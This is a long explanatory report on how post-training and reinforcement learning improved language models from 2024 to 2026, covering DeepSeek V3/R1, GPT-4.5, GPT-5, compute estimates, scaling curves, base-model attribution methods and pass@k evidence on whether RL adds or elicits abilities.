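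The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining V3 and 5,000 for the original V3's post-training. Post-training took about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for V3, and the 147,000 hours for R1 were about 5.5%. Post-training thus grew thirtyfold between releases a few weeks apart, but it was still small next to pretraining. These totals leave out preliminary experiments on smaller models and all human work. GPU-hours are also only a rough guide to FLOP, because generating millions of attempts uses the hardware differently from pretraining.

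### One base, several models

V3 and R1 share the same pretrained base, and DeepSeek published scores for both, so they are a rare publicly documented case of refinement producing large gains at the scale of a leading model.

| Benchmark | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
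| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (obeying format instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | – | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

(The AIME score for V3-Base is R1-Zero's score at the start of its training.)

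R1 solved about twice as many AIME problems as V3, but it gained only 2.3 points on MMLU. It gained seven points on software engineering. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking each attempt to repair real software takes so long. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning but without the other stages, was far better at mathematics than V3 but worse than the untuned base at following format instructions.

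The comparison between V3 and R1 probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from earlier models in the R1 series, so V3's score of 39.2 on AIME already included part of the benefit. The 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training don't include training those earlier models.

DeepSeek kept refining its V3 and R1 models during 2025. In March it released V3-0324, which has the same 671 billion parameters as V3, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it was pretrained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens. R1-0528, V3.1 and V3.2 followed. Even when models share a pretraining run, later gains don't necessarily all come from reinforcement learning, because a developer can also mid-train an old base between releases. The gains from V3 to R1 are easier to interpret because the two models came out within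 weeks of each other.

The base model still appears to matter. When DeepSeek gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B a similar course of reinforcement learning, it reached 47.0 on AIME, 31 points below R1-Zero. Early experiments on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that how well this training works depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

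A small model could get most of the benefit without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, and the model scored 72.6 on AIME, about 26 points higher than the same base model scored when trained with reinforcement learning. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3, though it did worse than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

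### Putting the gain in terms of compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to estimate how much pretraining this kind of refinement was worth. They applied compute-equivalent gain to whole models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, and used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o.

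On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. Early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold across three benchmarks, GPQA and two sets of competition mathematics. Ho and Berg think these models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from. They also think the improvement on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the improvement from the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all modern language models.

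They tried the same calculation on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter of which can answer with or without extended thinking. The central estimate was again around ten, but individual results ranged from 1 to 100. The estimate also depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

The OpenAI comparison has the same weakness, since nobody outside the company knows for certain which base model o1 used. The curves are fitted to only a few models, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data. There may not be enough text for a pretraining run that would match a very high score. Ho and Berg could not extend the method to DeepSeek, where the base model is known, because there were too few models to fit a curve and because V3 had already learned from an early version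 of R1.

The gain was fairly broad. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores from matched models with and without reasoning, about 10% showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than five points. Reasoning helped little with creative fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Still, benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, the kind of task RLVR trains on, so they may overstate the benefit on other kinds of tasks.

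### More reinforcement learning

Developers quickly spent more on this stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying what such increases buy, and found that the share of problems a model solves, $R$, follows an S-shaped curve as compute $C$ grows:

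$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a hypothetical model with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a $B$ of 2 (close to the value for the paper's best recipe) scores 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$. Doubling the compute takes it to 52%, doubling again to just under 58%, and a third doubling to about 59%.

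The formula predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first half of the run and found that the second half followed it closely. They measured this on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. The model also improved on AIME, but they leave open how well the curve predicts performance on different kinds of task.

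Some training choices raised the highest score the model could reach, while others only helped it get there sooner. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. A better base model again made reinforcement learning more effective, as a larger model with 16 expert networks passed the smaller model's score using one-sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute.

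Khatri and colleagues' recipe, ScaleRL, also illustrates the long tail of small improvements, since it combines only existing methods. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling of a basic recipe from 52% to 61%. But when they removed components one at a time from the finished recipe, including this one, the ceiling hardly changed and training mainly became less efficient. The improvements overlapped, so adding up their separate effects would have greatly exaggerated their combined value.

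A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), points out that the plateau usually appears only at the end of training runs far longer than most developers can afford. Before that, a simpler formula fits about as well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and $B_{\text{lin}}$ sets the slope. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable.

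On either formula, the first reasoning models needed little reinforcement learning compute partly because they started from almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Ten times as much would be 37.5% of pretraining compute. Another tenfold increase would take 3.75 times as much compute as pretraining and add at most as many points as the first increase did.

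### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

A reasoning model also costs more to use because it writes more. R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of competition problems from 2024, compared with 711 output tokens for GPT-4o. It used fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 for the hardest problems. If the extra tokens account for most of the gain, reinforcement learning looks more like a way to spend more on each answer than a cheap way to train a better model.

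Ho and Berg had divided the credit roughly evenly between training and longer thinking. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with the newer model's extended thinking turned off and then with it on. They attributed the gain with thinking off to training, and the additional gain with it on to longer thinking. Measured in compute, a tenfold gain would then combine about a threefold gain from each. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain they attributed to training may also have come from longer outputs.

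In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He drew a trend line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and extended it down to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. He used the gap between that point and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score to estimate what training adds when answer length stays the same. He attributed the rest of the improvement to the newer model's answers being up to 30 times as long.

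| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord noted that a straight trend line must eventually fail, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, but he got the same overall result with S-shaped curves. His calculation also relies on the guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base, some of the small gain at equal length would come from that base, which would strengthen his conclusion.

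The main reply is that a model has to learn how to use long answers. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of the competition problems, against 61.8% for R1. DeepSeek tested whether more tokens would help GPT-4o by having it attempt each problem 16 separate times and taking the most common answer. This used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely improved GPT-4o's score. On AIME 2024, 64 attempts per problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt.

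*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the difference to R1's ability to notice a mistake and go back, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another. This explanation is reasonable, but GPT-4o and R1 have different base models, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Majority voting is also only one way to use extra tokens. A fairer test would give V3-Base, or the original V3, as many tokens as R1 and the best available method for using them.

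Ord and DeepSeek both compared models at equal token budgets, but Ord used a small budget and DeepSeek a large one. Their results are compatible if training and longer responses help mostly in combination. The table uses Ord's figures for Mock AIME and one invented number, a 4-point gain for the old model from a large budget. GPT-4o gained about that much from majority voting on AIME.

| Points above the old model's usual score | Short answers | Long answers |
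|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 4 (invented) |
| Model with reasoning training | 4 | 49 |

Ord counted training first, which leaves 45 of the 49 points, or 92%, for longer answers. If length is counted first, longer answers get only 4 points, or 8%, and training gets the other 45. Averaging the two orders assigns half the improvement to each. If the old model could have gained 30 points from a larger budget, the average share for longer answers would be about 77%. Ord's figures therefore fairly describe what the new model gains from thinking longer, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the whole improvement reinforcement learning caused.

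How credit is divided between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning does not change what they cost. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. In Ord's data, it could increase the number of tokens thirtyfold.

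## 2025: new flagship models on older base models

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from a much larger pretraining run than any of the company's earlier models, and its reception was muted. GPT-5, released in August, did better on many tasks, probably with less training compute and perhaps on a base model more than a year old. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for either model, so the available figures are outside estimates.

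### GPT-4.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model for chat and says that more pretraining made it better at recognizing patterns and drawing connections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), after pretraining the company combined some new techniques with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, much as it had for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did not reason at length before it answered.

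Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. *GPT-4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists the model's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. According to ETCentric's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Model Sees Patterns and Thinks Creatively*, Sam Altman said OpenAI had to stagger the release because it had run out of GPUs.

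OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy liked GPT-4.5. In a post quoted in Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025), he wrote that everything was a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. OpenAI said in a white paper that GPT-4.5 was not a "frontier model", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model from Anthropic, which would have been "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

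People compared GPT-4.5, which had a new base model and an older kind of post-training, with reasoning models like o1 and o3, which probably used the newer kind on an older base. This comparison doesn't show what GPT-4.5's large base could have done with heavy reinforcement learning (RL). Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) similarly argues that GPT-4.5 is substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but probably wasn't trained very effectively with RL because that is inconvenient at such a size.

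### GPT-5

OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern because each dollar spent on post-training had begun to yield much larger gains.

Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling the post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling pretraining adds 200 units, while tripling post-training adds 2. A company with limited chips would naturally use them for post-training first.

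Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with older post-training methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same overall performance, with reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. The $200 million is about half of what Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 imply, and the tenfold saving in pretraining comes from its rough estimate of how much reasoning training helped on a few benchmarks. The example also keeps post-training at $2 million, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled up post-training as far as it could for GPT-5.

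According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable tasks, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and some people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. A smaller model would also cost less to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could instead have distilled a large model into a small one.

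This is a good explanation of why OpenAI might have chosen a smaller training run, but it is not direct evidence that the company did. Epoch AI says only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more compute than GPT-5. The comparison also depends on whether GPT-5's total should include the compute used to train any larger model that generated training data for it.

### The final run and the experiments

These figures cover only the final training run, which produced the released model. Developers also run many experiments to choose the data, settings and methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on compute to run models for users. GPT-4.5's final run, at about $390 million, would be roughly 8% of the research and development total.

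That spending was projected to be about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. The totals are uncertain because they come from press reports of documents prepared for investors before the end of 2024, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over several years. Still, even a sizable error would not close the gap between a few hundred million dollars and several billion, so discovering a refinement can take far more compute than applying it.

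### Had pretraining stalled?

Headlines announced the end of scaling in the fall of 2024, before GPT-4.5 came out. On its release, Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns and developers had turned to reasoning instead. *GPT-4.5* calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", the formulas that predict how models improve with size and data.

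This view rested on more than one disappointing release. Redwood Research noted in May 2025 that neither GPT-4.5 nor xAI's Grok 3 seemed much better than models with much less pretraining, and that people mostly blamed a shortage of good data. By Epoch AI's count, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o (Patel, Xie and Nishball, *TPUv7*, 2025).

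The same SemiAnalysis article cites Google's Gemini 3 as proof that a company could still do pretraining well, which suggests a problem at OpenAI more than a general limit. The firm had rejected the idea of a general limit a year earlier in *Scaling Laws*, where Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) complained about amateur forecasters declaring that scaling was over.

The main reply was that companies did not have enough chips for the next big step. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so a run 100 times as large would need roughly 830,000 H100s for the same period. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025, and it needed a large share of them to serve customers. GPT-4.5 was closer to a tenfold step up from GPT-4, so people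 who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting too much.

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". In other words, pretraining would look attractive again once reasoning training also needed a tenfold increase in compute for each further gain.

The shortage explains why so few companies attempted very large runs, but not why the completed runs were underwhelming. Redwood Research suspects that xAI used weaker methods than its rivals and made Grok 3 smaller than was ideal for its compute, probably to make it cheaper to run and easier to train with RL. These explanations are plausible, but in 2025 there was no large base model with first-rate post-training to test them against.

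### Clues that two models share a base

The claim that OpenAI was refining an old base rests largely on inferences by outsiders. The most useful evidence is how well a model answers questions about events in each month, since its accuracy should drop at the date its pretraining data ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for abrupt changes in the average score.

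| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Abrupt drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open model) | June 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | not stated | September 2023, July 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | not stated | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | not stated | July 2024 |

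(The stated cutoff for gpt-oss-120b is from OpenAI's own documentation.)

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to the first drop, 0.93 between the two drops and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained it on data up to early 2023 and then trained it further on a smaller amount of newer text. But they also found a drop in February 2023 in models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. Those models don't all share a base model, so the common date more likely reflects the questions or the web text available to everyone.

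The DeepSeek models are a useful check because they all descend from the V3 base. Encouragingly, their last drops fall within three weeks of one another, but only V3-0324 also has an earlier drop. The final date therefore seems easier to reproduce than the pattern of drops.

Even a clear drop can be hard to interpret. *Dated Data* (2024) found that models' knowledge of a particular source often ends well before the advertised cutoff, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. Refusals also lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions before its first drop and 47% between its first and second drops, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be caution acquired in post-training.

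Rare tokens offer another clue to whether two models share a base. OpenAI has used versions of the same tokenizer, the fixed list of words and word pieces into which a model splits text, for GPT-4o, o4-mini and gpt-oss. That is weak evidence of a shared base, since a company can keep its tokenizer while replacing everything else. But some entries on the list hardly ever appeared in the training text, and models handle these "glitch tokens" strangely. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 produced a Malayalam word for "people". Which glitch tokens a model can handle depends on its training data, so two models with the same base should tend to fail on the same ones. Differences in model size can confuse the comparison. GPT-5 correctly translated several Chinese glitch tokens that the smaller GPT-5 mini always got wrong.

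Word habits are less reliable evidence of a model's base. Sam Paech, who maintains a writing benchmark called EQ-Bench, counts the words and phrases that each model overuses in fiction, then builds a family tree with software made for biology. *Using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) places a new version of DeepSeek's R1 near Google's models, although the previous version was near OpenAI's and both were built on V3. DeepSeek had probably switched to Google's models to generate some of its training data, and R1 had picked up their style.

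A model's price and speed roughly indicate its size, because a larger model takes more computation per token. In Redwood Research's informal test, GPT-4.5 produced text about half as fast as Grok 3, which suggests that it used more than twice as many parameters per token. But developers also change prices because of new chips, longer contexts or competition. Two models of equal size can also have different base models.

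*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a more rigorous test of whether two models are related. It finds multiple-choice questions that one model confidently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually does not, then checks whether a second model makes the same mistakes. On 40 such questions, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its base model's choice 39 times, while an unrelated Qwen model matched it 10 times. Across 770 pairs of public models, the method identified 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. But choosing the questions requires the first model's scores for each possible next token, which outsiders don't have for OpenAI's closed models.

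### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2

In early 2026, members of an online forum sorted OpenAI's releases by how their knowledge varied by date. One member asked successive models about dated facts, such as when people had died, and plotted accuracy by date. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were all less accurate on facts from late 2023. The last three recovered somewhat on facts from the first half of 2024.

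The forum's favored explanation was that all four models came from one pretraining run, with data ending in late 2023, and that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared a later round of mid-training on newer text. If so, OpenAI's flagship models relied on the same pretraining for about a year and a half. SemiAnalysis's remark about GPT-4o fits this explanation, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

The base model of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was harder to identify. GPT-5.2 showed no dip in late 2023, its stated knowledge cutoff was eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, and it cost 40% more per token. Some contributors took these as signs of a new and larger base. Others pointed to reports that OpenAI did not fully retrain a base until GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 also answered about half as many of the questions correctly as GPT-5.1. That could be due to a different base, faulty mid-training or a greater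 reluctance to guess, although its rate of "I don't know" answers had not risen enough for reluctance alone to be a convincing explanation.

Mid-training is the biggest problem for this kind of inference. It can give an old base a later cutoff, fill in a gap that would have identified it, and make two different bases look alike if both receive the same recent data. Knowledge by date is also better evidence of shared data than of a shared training run. If OpenAI had pretrained a new model from scratch on largely the same dataset as GPT-4o, the new model could have inherited the late-2023 dip without sharing any parameters with GPT-4o.

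There were also reasons to doubt the grouping. One contributor argued that GPT-5 descended from GPT-4.1 but not from GPT-4o, because GPT-4o could produce speech and images itself and GPT-5 apparently could not. Another made an economic case for frequent retraining. If users of one model cost OpenAI $250 million a month to serve, a new base that was 40% cheaper to run would save $100 million in its first month, possibly enough to pay for itself. The counterargument was that replacing the old base can undo improvements from many months of careful tuning, which the company then has to make again.

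There is reasonably good evidence that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are closely related, and weaker evidence that they share GPT-4o's parameters. The evidence on GPT-5.2 is inconclusive. OpenAI's November 2026 figures for its own base models provide a further test.

### How long post-training could grow cheaply

The first increases in post-training compute barely changed total training compute. In the table, pretraining compute stays at 100 units and post-training compute rises tenfold with each row.

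| Post-training | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

After two tenfold increases, post-training uses as much compute as pretraining. At that point, doubling it takes as much additional compute as pretraining another base model of the same size, and increasing it tenfold takes as much as pretraining nine. In Epoch AI's illustration, two tenfold increases would take post-training from $2 million to $200 million, the amount Epoch AI assigned to pretraining GPT-4.5.

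Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, and would grow a thousandfold in a year. Such growth cannot continue once post-training makes up most of the training compute. Compute in the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, and Redwood Research expected about 3.5-fold a year in future. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that the rapid growth in reasoning training could not last much more than a year, and that OpenAI's next flagship would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

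After parity, a developer can no longer get the benefits of much more post-training at almost no extra cost. Whether a new base model is the better investment still depends on how much each option improves the model, and post-training might improve coding or mathematics more.

### What developers disclosed

The few public figures show how quickly the balance shifted. They are not strictly comparable, since some count chip time and others don't specify.

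| Model | Released | Post-training compute as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% |
| OpenAI's o-series, up to the first version of o3 | September 2024 to early 2025 | 1% to 30% (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570%, including mid-training |

OpenAI may have reached parity earlier than the table suggests. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that the RL run for the released version of o3 took about as much chip time as pretraining GPT-4. That estimate is well above Epoch AI's range for the earlier o-series models. Neither organization had OpenAI's records.

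Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives the clearest statement in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). The company reports that it scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for the first Composer, and that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then RL for the first Composer had already used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

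It is less clear how much compute that was. When the first Composer came out, Willison noted that a Cursor researcher had avoided saying whether it was built on an existing open model. If the base model was small, parity would have taken fairly little compute, so Composer 1.5 doesn't show that the largest developers had reached parity in their own flagship models.

Cursor was more open about the next generation. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model uses the same base as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released openly. Elsewhere, Cursor says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% was Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor's share was 5.7 times as large. Cursor's share includes further next-token training on code, so not all of it was reinforcement learning. Cursor also had a commercial reason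 to emphasize its own contribution.

By then Cursor was also preparing to replace its base model. It said in the Composer 2.5 announcement that it was working with SpaceXAI to train a significantly larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute.

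## 2025 to 2026: do refinements add abilities, bring them out or fit the tests?

Heavy spending on refinement, such as Cursor's, can improve models for only so long, and how long depends on what the extra training does. Some researchers think it mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has but rarely shows, which they call elicitation. In that case the base model limits the gains, and developers will eventually need a better base. Others think reinforcement learning can build abilities that the base lacked, so an old base could keep improving for much longer. Skeptics point out that developers train on material resembling the benchmarks, so part of a measured gain may come from practice for the test.

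The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that short training runs bring out abilities that models already have. There are a few good demonstrations of new abilities, mainly on artificial tasks, and clear signs that practice for the tests distorts comparisons on some benchmarks.

### The argument for elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* that post-training brings out abilities a model already has. He compares a model to a Formula 1 car. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small Ai2 model. Between its first and second versions, Ai2 raised its average on a group of tests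 from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has expressed a version of this view.

Lambert's main evidence is how little data RL needs. Developers had tried to teach models mathematics with worked examples, as many as 14.3 million in OpenMathInstruct 2. RL on a few thousand problems then produced much better results. That seems too few to teach a model mathematics from nothing, so it must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. Lambert thinks LIMA, which tuned a model on 1,000 examples, had the right intuition but was wrong to call the change superficial. He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, though he considers this far less efficient and says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

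The OLMoE result is weaker evidence than it looks. Interconnects counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of the 13 points may come from material the model had not seen before. An average score also doesn't show whether a model solves more problems or solves the same ones more often.

### Counting attempts

Researchers try to make that distinction with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem each time it tries, then for that problem

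$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. After RL, it solves 70% of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. The scores would be as follows.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |

The trained model is 21 times as good on a single attempt, but when both models get more than about 60 attempts, the base model solves more of the test. RL has made the model far more reliable on most problems but no longer able to solve the others.

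In a real test nobody knows $p$. The tester instead collects $n$ answers to each problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of university science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

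They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training on those problems and on 821 similar ones they had held out.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
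| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's one-attempt scores and barely reduced the range of problems it could solve in many attempts. The next 300 steps mostly improved its performance on the training problems. They raised the one-attempt score by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on the held-out problems, where the 256-attempt score fell by more than 4 points.

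The lists of solved problems overlap heavily. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

This method may count lucky guesses, since the answer to a competition problem is usually a single number and a model with hundreds of attempts may stumble on it. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had correctly answered 25 GSM8K problems that were very hard for it, and for 24 of them it had reasoned validly at least once. On AIME, it had done so for five out of six problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass all the tests.

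Some of the gain on a single attempt also comes from answers that are more coherent and better formatted. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no examples in the prompt, and those models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. This makes the base models' wins at high $k$ more impressive, but it also means the score of 9.9 understates Qwen2.5-7B's mathematical ability.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested the same claim on 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen math model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after RL. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. These problems are easy, however, so the test provides little evidence about hard ones.

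With distillation, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. A refinement can therefore extend what a small model can do, at least when a stronger model supplies the solutions.

### Gains that the average hides

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total fell.

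They trace the losses to the way RLVR spends its effort. A typical run makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably somewhere near 1 in 8, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is then

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

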